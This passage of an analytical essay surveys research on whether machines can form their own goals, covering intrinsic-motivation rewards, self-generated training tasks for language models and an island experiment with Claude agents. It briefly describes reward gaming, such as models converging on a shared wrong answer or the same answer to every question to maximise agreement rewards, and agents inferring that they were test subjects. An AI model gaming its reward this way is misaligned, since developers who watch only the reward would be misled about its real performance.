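Selection without a written criterion has produced flexible pursuit of goals at least once, in animals, though this leaves open whether those goals are in any sense evolution's own. The program soups are tiny compared with the process that produced animals. Adami and LaBar estimate that human DNA contains about half a billion bits of information that matters for survival. A 32-byte program has 256 bits, about a two-millionth of that, for both copying itself and calculating.

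The soups also involve little trial and error compared with biological evolution. In Cicala and colleagues' experiment, the computer selected about 56 per cent of the 524,288 programs in each epoch, or roughly 290 billion selections over a million epochs. A dense bacterial culture has around a billion cells per millilitre, so about 300 millilitres contain as many cells as a whole run had selections. Bacteria and their descendants have been evolving for more than three billion years. The absence of flexible goals in the soups is therefore weak evidence that this kind of selection could not produce them in a computer.

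More computation might not be enough to keep producing new kinds of programs. Tierra's programs eventually stopped producing anything new, even though no rule in the system made them stop. An animal's surroundings contain food, weather, predators and rivals, which can reward many different abilities. A program in the 2024 soup interacts only with another string of 64 bytes, and a short copying loop can overwrite nearly all of them. Cicala and colleagues made further abilities useful to programs by adding polynomials, which people had to choose.

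## Rewards that an agent computes from its own learning

Unlike the programs in the soups, a learning agent can find tasks in what it does not yet know or cannot yet do. An intrinsic reward depends on the agent's own state or learning, such as its prediction error, and not on success at an outside task. Novelty search compared the members of a population, whereas an intrinsic reward guides a single agent while it learns. Designers usually add it to an outside reward:

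r = r_outside + β × r_intrinsic,

where they choose the weight β. This helps in a long maze, for example, where the outside reward comes only at the exit. If they leave out the outside reward altogether, the agent has to find something to do without one.

### Prediction error

A common intrinsic reward pays the agent for being surprised. The agent has a second network, the forward model f, which predicts the next situation s′ from the current situation s and the action a. The reward is the squared error of the prediction:

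r = ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖².

Training improves the forward model's predictions and steers the policy towards places where those predictions are still wrong. The agent may get a large reward for opening a door for the first time, but almost none for crossing a room it has already crossed a hundred times.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with this reward alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. They hid the signal that a game has ended, because it reveals much of what the game's designer wants. For example, in *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, an agent that gets 1 point for every step it stays alive will reach a high score. Without the signal, dying only sends the agent back to the start of the game. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because they had seen the start many times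 and could predict it well, so returning there earned them little reward.

Predicting every pixel worked badly, so the forward model predicted a compressed description of the picture instead. One version took this description from an untrained network with random parameters. Another used a network trained to infer the agent's action from the pictures before and after it. This training favours the parts of the picture that the agent can affect. Agents using the untrained network beat random play in 70 per cent of the Atari games, and agents using the trained one did so in 75 per cent. Random play is easy to beat, but some of the agents' scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the game score itself.

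In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent that trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels. When curious agents controlled both paddles in *Pong*, their rallies became so long that the game's emulator stopped working properly.

Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are partly responsible for these results. Designers arrange games so that players who make progress keep meeting something new, so an agent that seeks surprises often raises its score too. In *Breakout*, for example, the pattern of bricks gets more complicated with every brick the ball destroys. The study is therefore weak evidence about environments that nobody designed to be interesting. Even among the games, the curious agents did worse than random play in a few, such as *Ice Hockey*.

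### Endless noise

Surprise can also come from something the agent will never learn to predict. Burda and colleagues tested this in a maze of nine rooms with a reward for reaching the last one. Agents with only this reward never found the room, while agents also rewarded for surprise usually learned to reach it every time. The team then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still reached the goal consistently after long training.

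Suppose a screen shows black (0) or white (1) at random. The best prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is always 0.25. Suppose also that the error in a new room starts at 1 and halves with each visit. Learning progress rewards the agent for the fall in error instead of the error itself:

r = error before the latest update − error after it.

| Visit | Room: error | Room: fall in error | Screen: error | Screen: fall in error |
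|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1.00** | – | 0.25 | – |
| 2 | **0.50** | **0.50** | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | **0.25** | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.13 | **0.13** | **0.25** | 0 |
| 5 | 0.06 | **0.06** | **0.25** | 0 |

From the fourth visit onward, an agent rewarded for prediction error gets more reward from the screen than from the room. An agent rewarded for learning progress gets no reward from the screen, and its reward from the room fades only when there is little left to learn there.

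A single observation is a poor measure of progress, because the old model may have predicted a random picture correctly by luck. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) therefore train another network to estimate the old model's average error, and subtract the new model's error from that estimate. They also take the logarithm of the errors, so halving a small error gives the same reward as halving a large one.

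They compared their method with others in MountainCar, a standard task in which a car has to get out of a valley. They replaced the usual reward with three rewarded points in random places and measured how many of 100 combinations of position and speed the car reached. In the noisy version, an extra action freezes the car and shows the agent random numbers. The results are averages of five runs:

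| Intrinsic reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | **67.0%** |
| Disagreement between several forward models | **91.2%** | 61.0% |
| Prediction error on features that reveal the agent's action | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning progress lost the least when the noise was added, but it explored less than the other two methods in the version without noise. Its lead in the noisy version is smaller than the variation between its own runs. In a three-dimensional maze without noise, a method that rewards distance from remembered places also did slightly better than learning progress. Learning progress therefore protects against noise, but a designer who knows that there is no noise may do better with another reward.

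The last row also weakens the case for a popular remedy. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) recommends features that reveal the agent's action as an easy way to ignore noise. That should work for a television that is always on, but in Hou and colleagues' test, the agent's own action started the noise. The random numbers then showed which action the agent had taken, which is probably why the features did not filter them out.

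The method also made progress on *Montezuma's Revenge*, the game on which MuZero scored zero. When Hou and colleagues added learning progress to the game's score, their agent earned a meaningful number of points within 20 million steps. The methods they compared it with needed at least 40 million to reach similar scores. The agent's intrinsic reward had been declining but rose sharply when the agent entered a part of the game it had not seen before.

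### Control over the future

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next. An agent with this reward looks for situations in which it has many options and can predict what each of them will do. The formula is

E(s) = max [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)],

where H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the next situation S′ before anyone knows the action A, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. In the middle of an open floor, a robot that can step in four directions can reliably reach four different cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a dead end, three of the four steps run into a wall and leave it where it was. It can then only leave or stay, which is 1 bit.

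The random screen adds nothing to empowerment, because knowing the agent's action does not help predict the next picture. But a working remote control with 16 channels gives the agent 4 bits, twice as much as the open floor. An agent that maximises empowerment may therefore stay beside the remote control and change channels indefinitely. Belikov calls this behaviour "camping on a toy" and thinks that changing the agent probably cannot fix it.

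Looking only one step ahead can also make an agent miss control that it has. Suppose it makes two choices between 0 and 1, and a light then comes on if they differ. If the agent chooses at random, neither choice alone affects the chance that the light comes on, but the two together determine whether it does. The agent therefore has 1 bit of control over two steps.

Agents in a group can play with each other by controlling each other's replies. If one agent can send any of 16 messages and another always repeats the message it receives, the sender has 4 bits of control over the reply. The messages can be random and don't need to convey anything useful.

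**Skill diversity.** Another approach rewards an agent for behaving in ways that an observer can tell apart. The best-known version is DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need". At the start of each episode, the program draws a skill number z and gives it to the policy. A second network, q, sees the states that the agent visits and guesses the number. The reward is

r = log q(z | s) − log p(z),

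where p(z) is the probability of drawing that skill. DIAYN also encourages varied actions within each skill. With four equally likely skills, a state from which the network gives the right number a probability of 0.9 earns log₂ (0.9 / 0.25) = 1.85 bits. If the network can only guess at random, the reward is zero. The agent therefore learns to take each skill to different states, such as one skill for each corner of a room.

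But states can be close together and still easy to tell apart. In Belikov's example, an agent starts in the centre of a circle and assigns each skill a slice. One small step into the right slice reveals the skill, so the agent can leave almost the whole circle unexplored. DIAYN also does not teach the agent how to combine its skills to get something done. A reward for novelty could push the agent further from the centre, and Belikov recommends combining rewards that fail in different ways. He adds that any fixed set of intrinsic rewards can still stop producing new behaviour, because an agent that has found a limited collection of behaviours that score well may just repeat them.

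Belikov mainly proposes changing the environment so that every action uses energy and an agent with little energy moves less precisely. Low energy would reduce the agent's control over what happens next, so an agent that maximises empowerment would have a reason to look for food even though no formula rewards eating. He has only proposed this experiment, so we don't yet know whether such agents would leave their toys to eat.

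### Goals that an agent sets for itself

The rewards so far score each step. A program can also have an agent choose a particular outcome and then reward it for reaching that outcome. Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, trained agents like this in small grid worlds full of objects that can change when they meet. His method, ULEE, works as follows:

1. A search policy explores a new world. Its reward is higher for reaching situations that the main agent would find hard to reach.
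2. A network predicts how difficult each of these situations would be as a goal. Difficulty is the main agent's failure rate in its last few attempts, after it has had some earlier attempts to practise.
3. The program picks a goal at random from those that are neither too easy nor too hard.
4. The main agent tries to reach it, and the result helps to train the network that predicts difficulty.

Suppose the limits on difficulty are 0.2 and 0.8. A goal that the agent reached in all of its last four attempts has a difficulty of 0, so the program leaves it out. A goal that it reached only once in four attempts has a difficulty of 0.75 and remains a candidate. As the agent improves, its old goals become too easy and harder ones take their place. When Pappalardo later gave the agents unfamiliar tasks, these agents explored and adapted better than agents that had trained with DIAYN or had no earlier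 training.

Pappalardo set the limits and decided what could count as a goal. By default, a goal is a count of each kind of object in the grid, so an agent can aim to have one fewer key but not to stand in a particular corner. He notes that this choice builds in an inductive bias about "which behaviors are worth mastering".

### Gershman's subjective functions

Difficulty is only one possible standard for choosing goals. In *Subjective functions* (December 2025), the psychologist Samuel Gershman proposed that an agent should choose goals by how much better they will turn out than it expects. An agent that instead judged each goal by the reward it expected to get would repeat an easy goal forever or, if it could choose any reward function, pick one that rewards everything.

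His proposal uses the temporal-difference error. An agent with a goal g keeps an estimate V̂ of its expected return from each state. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the error is

δ = r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s).

It is positive if the step went better than the agent expected, and many learning algorithms use it to correct V̂. Gershman defines the appeal of a goal, U, as the expected discounted sum of these errors on the way to it. If V̂ stays fixed during the attempt, most of the terms cancel:

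δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + … = (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) − V̂(s₀).

The later estimates cancel in pairs, like the potentials in the shaping bonuses of Ng and colleagues, so only the first one remains. The expected value of the rewards in brackets is the true value V, which gives

U = V − V̂.

Once the agent has chosen a goal, maximising U therefore leads to the same behaviour as maximising the ordinary return. The two differ only when the agent compares goals.

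In the earlier five-cell corridor, γ = 0.9 and the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the end, goal A. The true value of goal A from cell 0 is 0.729. Goal B is seven steps away in another direction, so its value is 0.9⁶ = 0.531. The agent can walk to either goal but has not yet learned their values.

| Practice with goal A | V̂ for A | U for A | U for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | **0.729** | 0.531 |
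| Half learned | 0.365 | 0.365 | **0.531** |
| Mastered | 0.729 | 0 | **0.531** |

On its first walk to A, the agent's errors are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and their discounted sum is 0.9³ = 0.729. Once it has mastered A, every error on the walk is zero, so the agent switches to B, although A is still worth more. A goal behind a locked door does not attract it either, because both V and V̂ are zero. Rewarding everything would not help for long, since V̂ would soon rise to match V.

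An agent that has mastered all its goals would have no reason to prefer one to another. Gershman therefore also considers a mixture, V − (1 − α)V̂, where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.2, goal A has an appeal of 0.146 after mastery and goal B has 0.106. The agent still tries B while B is new, but returns to A once it has mastered both.

Gershman uses the theory to explain several findings about people and animals. For example, people get used to good fortune, and they often prefer payments that rise over time even when the total is lower. The theory also predicts that people will avoid information when V̂ is too high, because it would disappoint them, and seek it when V̂ is too low. People at risk of Huntington's disease, for instance, tend to underestimate their risk and avoid the genetic test. In one experiment, pigeons chose an option that rewarded them half as often as the alternative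 but came with coloured lights that signalled the result.

Researchers made these observations before the theory existed, so although the observations fit the theory, they don't test it. The theory can also explain both seeking and avoiding information, depending on whether V̂ is too low or too high. A proper test would have to measure people's expectations first and then predict whether they will seek or avoid information.

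Gershman has also not shown that a machine with this rule would work. The agent cannot calculate V − V̂ directly, because if it knew V it would already have corrected V̂. Instead, it has to learn to predict which goals will turn out better than expected. He says the framework is not yet a practical algorithm. It remains to be tested whether such an agent would try a wide range of goals and whether the method would cope with a very large number of them.

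### Exploration without a reward for exploring

An agent may also explore without any reward written by its programmer. In single-goal contrastive reinforcement learning, the programmer gives the agent one state to reach, g, but no outside reward, bonuses or easier goals along the way. The agent learns a list of numbers, ψ(s), for each state s. Training makes these lists similar for states that follow each other and dissimilar for unrelated states. The agent then prefers actions whose likely results resemble g, as measured by the dot product ψ(s)·ψ(g).

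Agents trained this way explored effectively even before they first reached the goal. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) explained why in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*. At first, all the lists are nearly the same, so every state resembles the goal. Training removes what the lists have in common from the states that the agent visits, because it does not help to tell states apart. Those states stop resembling the goal, so the agent moves on to unvisited states, which still resemble it. For example, similarity to the goal might fall from 0.9 to 0.1 in the first room but stay at 0.9 in the next. When the agent reaches the goal, the states on the successful route become similar to the goal, and the agent starts to repeat that route.

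This explanation predicts that the agent would explore even if the goal did not exist. The team gave one agent a random list of numbers that matched no state, and it still moved through the rooms one after another. They also gave a patch of floor the same list as the goal. The agent often detoured to the patch, even on trips that ended at the real goal.

The agent still explored efficiently in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between three pegs, when the team replaced the neural networks with a table that stored a short list of numbers for each state. When the table instead stored a separate similarity for every pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience. The team therefore attributes the efficient exploration to low-rank representations, in which a few numbers for each state determine its similarity to all the others.

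Bastankhah and colleagues tested only tasks in which an agent has to reach a given state, and they have not proved how much experience the method needs in general. Their results show that a programmer can leave out the heuristic for exploring. The agent did not choose its goal, so the experiments did not test whether someone has to supply one.

### The rule and the goals it produces

Pappalardo wrote the rule his agents use to choose goals but left the choice to them, as a teacher might when telling pupils to pick a project that is neither too easy nor too hard. Much of the dispute about whether such agents "set their own goals" comes from treating writing the rule and choosing the goals as one decision.

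The rule is itself an objective that a person wrote, so, as with novelty search, none of these agents counts against claim 2, that a human must write the criterion. The programmer also decides how the agent describes the world, which limits the goals it can have. Amir and colleagues argue that in people and animals, goals instead influence how they describe the world. Someone who only wants to reach a park can treat all routes there as the same, but someone who also wants coffee has to distinguish the routes that pass a café. An agent whose goals are counts of objects cannot become interested in corners and then start to distinguish them.

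An agent can surprise its programmer while pursuing the goal it was given, as Samuel's checkers program could. The usual reply, that the programmers did not foresee what their agents would do, therefore proves little unless the unforeseen outcome was itself a goal and not just a means to one. The long rallies in *Pong* were probably a means, since the agents would stop earning reward from a rally once they could predict it. A defender of claim 3 can say that the agents' goal was surprise, as the criterion stated.

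This defence is harder to make for Pappalardo's agents. While an agent is practising, its reward depends on reaching a particular arrangement of objects that his rule doesn't mention. Saying that its real goal is to practise at the right level of difficulty doesn't help predict what it will do next, just as saying that a chess player only wants to be amused doesn't help predict the player's next move. If the agent finds another way to its arrangement when the first is blocked, the arrangement is a better guide to its behaviour, and claim 3 is false for that agent.

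Claim 4, that a machine's goals are its programmers' goals or follow from them, is better supported in this case. Pappalardo wanted agents that adapt quickly to new tasks, and the agents practised goals as a means to that end. An agent that stays beside a remote control is more like Wiener's bottle factory, because it does what its formula rewards without serving any purpose of the person who wrote it.

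## Language models that set their own tasks

The agents in Pappalardo's grids could aim only for a count of objects, because he had decided what could be a goal. A language model can describe almost any task in words or code, so it can write its own tasks, but it still needs a reward to learn from them. To avoid relying on outside answers, developers have based the reward on the results of running the model's code, on agreement among its answers, or on its confidence in what it writes.

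### Exercises checked by running code

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one language model both invent programming exercises and solve them. Each exercise consists of a program, an input and the output that the program produces. Suppose the program doubles every number in a list and adds up the results, so the input 1, 2, 3 gives 12. The model can practise on this in three ways:

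- Deduction: it sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- Abduction: it sees the program and the output, and looks for an input that fits. A list containing only 6 would also be right.
- Induction: it sees some inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program. Further pairs, which it has not seen, test the result.

Nobody has to supply the right answers, because a Python interpreter runs each proposed program and records the output. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages, or give different outputs on two runs. As a solver, the model gets 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted one. As a proposer of valid exercises, it gets

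r = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and r = 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1,

where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the exercise earns 0.875, and if seven succeed, it earns 0.125. Zhao and colleagues say that this favours moderate difficulty, but by the formula the best exercise is one that the solver hardly ever gets right.

"Absolute Zero" describes language models that trained on problems they set themselves, starting from one supplied exercise, a program that returns its input unchanged. A 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, already specialised in code, raised its average on nine coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model that others had trained on human-made problems scored 48.6. On mathematics alone, the self-taught model scored 39.1 and the best of the others 45.8. Meta's Llama 3.1, trained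 the same way, gained only 3.2 points, less than it gained from ordinary mathematics problems.

The "zero" refers only to data for this stage of training, since the model had already learned from human text and code. People also chose the kinds of exercise, the programming language and both reward formulas, and prompted the model to produce exercises unlike the earlier ones. The model's freedom is therefore like that of Pappalardo's agents, though it has far more exercises to choose from.

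### Agreement as a reward

Most subjects have no code interpreter that can check an answer. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a vote instead. The model answers each question 64 times, and the program treats the most common answer as correct. Responses with that answer get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.

Training a model on its own most common answer works when the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake. Suppose it gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and each of six wrong answers 10 per cent of the time. A single attempt is usually wrong, but the most common of 64 answers is almost certainly right. Training on that answer then makes the model more likely to be right on each attempt.

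Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 with extra training in mathematics, improved from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 46.7 to 83.4 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. It got slightly worse at graduate-level science questions. Llama 3.1 also improved on MATH-500, from 48.6 to 63.7 per cent. The models trained on the test questions, though without the answers, so these scores are not comparable with those of a model that has not trained on them. But training on one test also improved scores on others.

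The vote goes wrong when many attempts share the same mistake. Suppose the right answer is 15, but a tempting slip leads to 12. Suppose also that each round of training doubles the weight of the rewarded answer relative to the others:

| Round | 12 (wrong) | 15 (right) | 9 (wrong) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 67% | 20% | 13% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 89% | 7% | 4% | 0.89 |
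| 5 | **97%** | 2% | 1% | **0.97** |

A developer who watched only the reward would think training was going well while the model was losing the ability to produce the right answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle and uses an outside tool to check answers instead of relying on agreement alone, so it can correct a wrong answer that most of the model's attempts share.

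Two other papers try to get better signals from the model's own answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a vote discards most of the information in the answers, since a result of 33 to 31 produces the same reward target as one of 60 to 4. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is about the period in which the right answer loses its majority. Its method tracks the leading answer's share of the vote and how often the lead has changed, among other things, and intervenes when a problem seems at risk of this. These two figures cannot be enough by themselves, because in the table the leading answer's share rises steadily and the lead never changes, exactly as would happen if 12 were right.

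The reward is highest when all the answers agree, whatever they are, so a model could get the full reward by answering "1" to every question. In 2025, Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues reported that a model trained on its own votes became more accurate at first, but after longer training it gave the same answer regardless of the question.

### Confidence as a reward

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, dispensed with the vote as well. Their method, Intuitor, rewards a response according to how sure the model was of each word. If V is the number of possible next words and pⱼ is the probability the model gives to word j, the score at that point is

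−(1/V) × Σ log(V × pⱼ),

and the reward is the average over the response. With four possible words, equal probabilities of 0.25 score 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 score 0.43, and 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score 2.08. The formula contains nothing about whether the favoured word is right.

The team trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems, using different rewards:

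| Reward | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval-O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | **63.6%** | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Most common answer | **63.6%** | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Confidence | 61.2% | **15.3%** | **41.6%** |

Rewarding the model for confidence worked almost as well as rewarding it for correct answers on mathematics, and better on code, which the training problems did not cover. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the confidence reward covers the whole chain of reasoning, not just the result.

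Much of the gain probably came from models learning to write coherent answers that drew on what they already knew. A smaller model scored 0.2 per cent on a test of school mathematics before it was trained on its own confidence, and 71.1 per cent afterwards. It could not have learned arithmetic from a measure of confidence, but it had often produced repetitive text before training, and training seems to have corrected this.

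The method assumes that a model is usually more confident when it is right. If the model is confident in a wrong answer, the reward makes it more confident in that answer. The usual penalty for moving too far from the original model limits this damage, but it also limits what the model can learn.

### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on the correct answers. In the paper's first version, they also reported gains of 24.1 points from rewarding incorrect answers and 27.1 from rewarding majority-vote answers.

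On this model, voting added less than 6 points more than random rewards did. Zuo and colleagues used a different set-up, but this small difference makes it hard to say how much of the gain they reported for the same model came from voting. One of Shao's co-authors says in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that most papers on this kind of training used Qwen 2.5 models. Random rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, so the 15-point gain from voting on Llama 3.1 is better evidence for voting than the larger gains on Qwen.

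Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a rule in the usual training algorithm that limits how much an update can change each word's probability. If the limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times the old value, a word with a probability of 0.1 cannot rise above 0.12 in one step. A word with a probability of 0.9 never reaches its upper limit of 1.08, because a probability cannot exceed 1, but the lower limit still prevents large falls. Random rewards push words up as often as down, so the unequal limits can leave a small drift towards whatever the model already tends to write.

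In Qwen2.5-Math, one such tendency is to reason by writing code without running it. With spurious rewards, the share of answers containing such code rose from 65 to over 90 per cent. If this account is right, the training had a criterion that was not in the reward function. It favoured the model's existing habits, one of which happened to be useful.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives a less charitable explanation for the gains from random rewards, which is that the model had already seen the test. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports the main evidence. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, and Llama 3.1 in 3.8 per cent. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards led to steady improvement, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. The gains from random rewards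 also largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) goes further and claims to locate the layers of the network where spurious rewards activate memorised answers. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes much of what the paper sets out to explain.

Other findings fit neither account well. According to *Mirage or Method?* (2025), spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, although the model almost never reasoned in code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly makes the model's output less varied. The researchers believe the problems they used for training were not in Qwen's training data, but a model may still have seen the test problems.

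*Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open because the experiments used different prompts, models and clipping rules. It concludes that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful. To show that a model has taught itself something, a developer would at least have to test it on new problems, use several model families, and compare the results with those from random rewards.

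### Thirty hours on an island

The models in these experiments still received problems or instructions to write some. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave their agents no problems and no instructions to write any. The MIT team connected Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to a body in a simulated world. Thirteen agents each spent thirty hours on a separate copy of the same island.

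The island has platforms of various heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Its highest point is the Spire. An agent receives a text description of everything around it and acts through six commands, such as jumping, picking things up and throwing them. The island has no scoring system. Every hour, the program restores the island and starts a new session with the model, but the agent keeps its notes and any programs it has written.

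The agents started out identically but spent their time very differently. Eight reached the top of the Spire, some by stacking cubes against it and others by using the rock as a step. Agent 12 never climbed a platform but drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, among them a butterfly, an hourglass and a sailboat. Agent 9 spelled its name in cubes and bowled the rock at ten more cubes. Some agents rested for a while, answering each automatic prompt with a single full stop.

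Agents also made their own tasks harder. Agent 1 placed eight cubes around a structure and set out to hop from one to the next without touching the ground. Agent 10 wrote a program for juggling two cubes, which reported fifty successful rounds in 2.4 seconds. Since a thrown cube takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall, the agent found that its program had mostly been grabbing each cube again just after releasing it. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter conditions.

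Cloos and colleagues compare this behaviour with theories of play and find self-made rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and goals that the agents pursue for their own sake and readily change. They leave open whether the agents enjoy anything. A language model scored the transcripts for these features and gave Opus about five times the score of Haiku, a smaller Claude model. But the scoring model was also a Claude model, and its instructions described the features to look for, so the recordings of what the agents did are better evidence than the scores.

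### What the agents learned

The team then gave these agents four tasks, with an hour for each, and compared them with 13 newcomers. Both groups used the same model with the same parameters, but the newcomers' notes were empty.

| Result | After 30 hours | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Built more than two five-block towers | **8 of 13** | 2 of 13 |
| Most five-block towers by one agent | **16** | 6 |
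| Average number of objects placed on the Spire | **10.3** | 3.5 |
| Failed to throw a block onto the Spire from the ground | **3 of 13** | more than half |

Twelve cubes are enough for only two towers, so to build more, an agent has to know that throwing the rock hard enough produces new cubes. The groups are small, but if experience made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one in the first row would occur in only about 4 per cent of such comparisons. In the fourth task, building the tallest possible tower, the groups did about equally well, and two of the experienced agents did worse than every newcomer.

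Editing the notes showed what the agents had learned. When the team deleted every mention of the rock trick from agent 2's notes, the agent built two towers on average instead of six, and its other results did not change. Agent 1 had discovered that jumping while throwing a block sends it much higher. Without its notes on this, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to get a block onto the Spire. In another task, however, it placed more objects on the Spire without these notes, probably because it went back to carrying them up. Agent 7 had written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them, but it built taller towers without that note.

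The designers had planned the rock trick but did not know about the jumping throw, which relied on a rule that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 added when it wrote the code for the island. Six agents found the jumping throw, so they learned something that no person had hidden for them to find.

The edits are strong evidence that the agents used what they had written, though each edit involved only one selected agent. The experiment doesn't show that agents learn better from free activity than from assigned exercises, because no group spent thirty hours on such exercises.

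### How much direction remained

Each agent's folder contained a file describing the agent as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring, so the agents may have been following this description. To test this, the team ran five more agents without the file and with a much shorter system prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of their activities. This is fairly good evidence against that explanation, although five agents were too few to reveal a small effect.

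The agents still had other instructions. Their notebooks had no entries but included instructions to record techniques that would help them later, and to mark each uncertain belief as a hypothesis, along with what would confirm or refute it. Trying to fill in such a notebook gives an agent a reason to experiment, which could explain some of the agents' tests of how things move, but probably not the sailboat.

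The agents also had little chance to do nothing. The model often ended its turn and waited, and the program replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Cloos and colleagues introduced the hourly restarts because agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. The agents chose their activities, but these replies and restarts helped keep them active for the thirty hours.

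Some agents may have suspected they were in an experiment. In early runs, before the team isolated them properly, agents inferred from nearby folders that they were test subjects and began to write about what the test might be. The final set-up removed those clues, but a lone body on an island full of movable objects could still have suggested an experiment.

The choice of model mattered more than the description of a curious character. The team gave the full instructions, including that description, to five agents using GPT-5.5 and five using Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. These agents did far less than the Opus agents. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents reported making a pattern on the ground. The three models ran in different coding programs, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the island and the instructions were not enough to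 produce the variety seen with Opus, so much of it probably came from the model's training.

### Aims that come from text

The agents' pursuits are recognisably human. No file mentioned bowling, basketball, Orion or Christmas trees, but all four are common in the text on which language models train.

A language model can learn aims as well as facts by predicting the next word. Suppose a diary entry reads, "I have now climbed every hill on the island except one, so tomorrow I will". To predict the next words well, the model has to continue with climbing the last hill, since that is what the writer evidently wants. If a program turns the model's words into movements, a model that continues the diary this way also sets off up the hill. The aim comes from the diary, since the loss function rewards only the prediction.

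Later training is another possible source of the agents' aims. Developers train models like Claude to finish long programming tasks and to respond in ways that people rate highly. That could encourage an agent to persist, check its results and report a success, as agent 10 did with its juggling. Cloos and colleagues argue that memorised examples cannot be the whole explanation, because the agents acquired useful knowledge about a world they had never seen. This is convincing for the knowledge but not for the aims, since the agents could have learned about a new world while pursuing familiar aims.

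The experiment therefore doesn't show goals arising without people, but it is evidence against the idea that somebody has to specify them. No training took place on the island, so no reward function determined the choice between bowling and drawing, and nobody at MIT or Anthropic had asked for a circuit of eight cubes without touching the ground. Samuel's claim that nothing comes out that has not been put in still holds if it covers everything in the training text, though most of the people who wrote that text were not programmers.

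Comparing two models on the same island could show which stage of training leads a model to set itself challenges. One model would have only pretraining, and the other would also have gone through the later stages. If only the second kept setting itself challenges, the rewards that developers chose would be the more likely source of this behavior. The comparison would be hard to run fairly, because a model with only pretraining may not use commands well enough to do much on the island.

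## Learned goals that nobody specified

Several agents on the island behaved as if they were trying to reach the top of the Spire, though nobody had told them to. Whether they had a goal depends on what counts as having one, and the four main accounts differ even on simple cases, such as a thermostat, a self-copying program from one of the soups, and an agent that has learned from rewards to navigate mazes.

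### What it takes to have a goal

Wiener had proposed a test for purpose 17 years before his exchange with Samuel. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a final condition. They thought that reaching such a condition requires negative feedback, in which the remaining error controls what the machine does next. A torpedo that steers by signals from its target has a purpose in this sense. A clock does not, even though somebody built it for a purpose, because its movement has no final condition. The thermostat passes the test because the gap between the actual and the chosen temperature switches the heating on. The self-copying program fails because it runs the same loop whether or not the copy is turning out well. The maze agent passes if it uses what it sees to correct its course.

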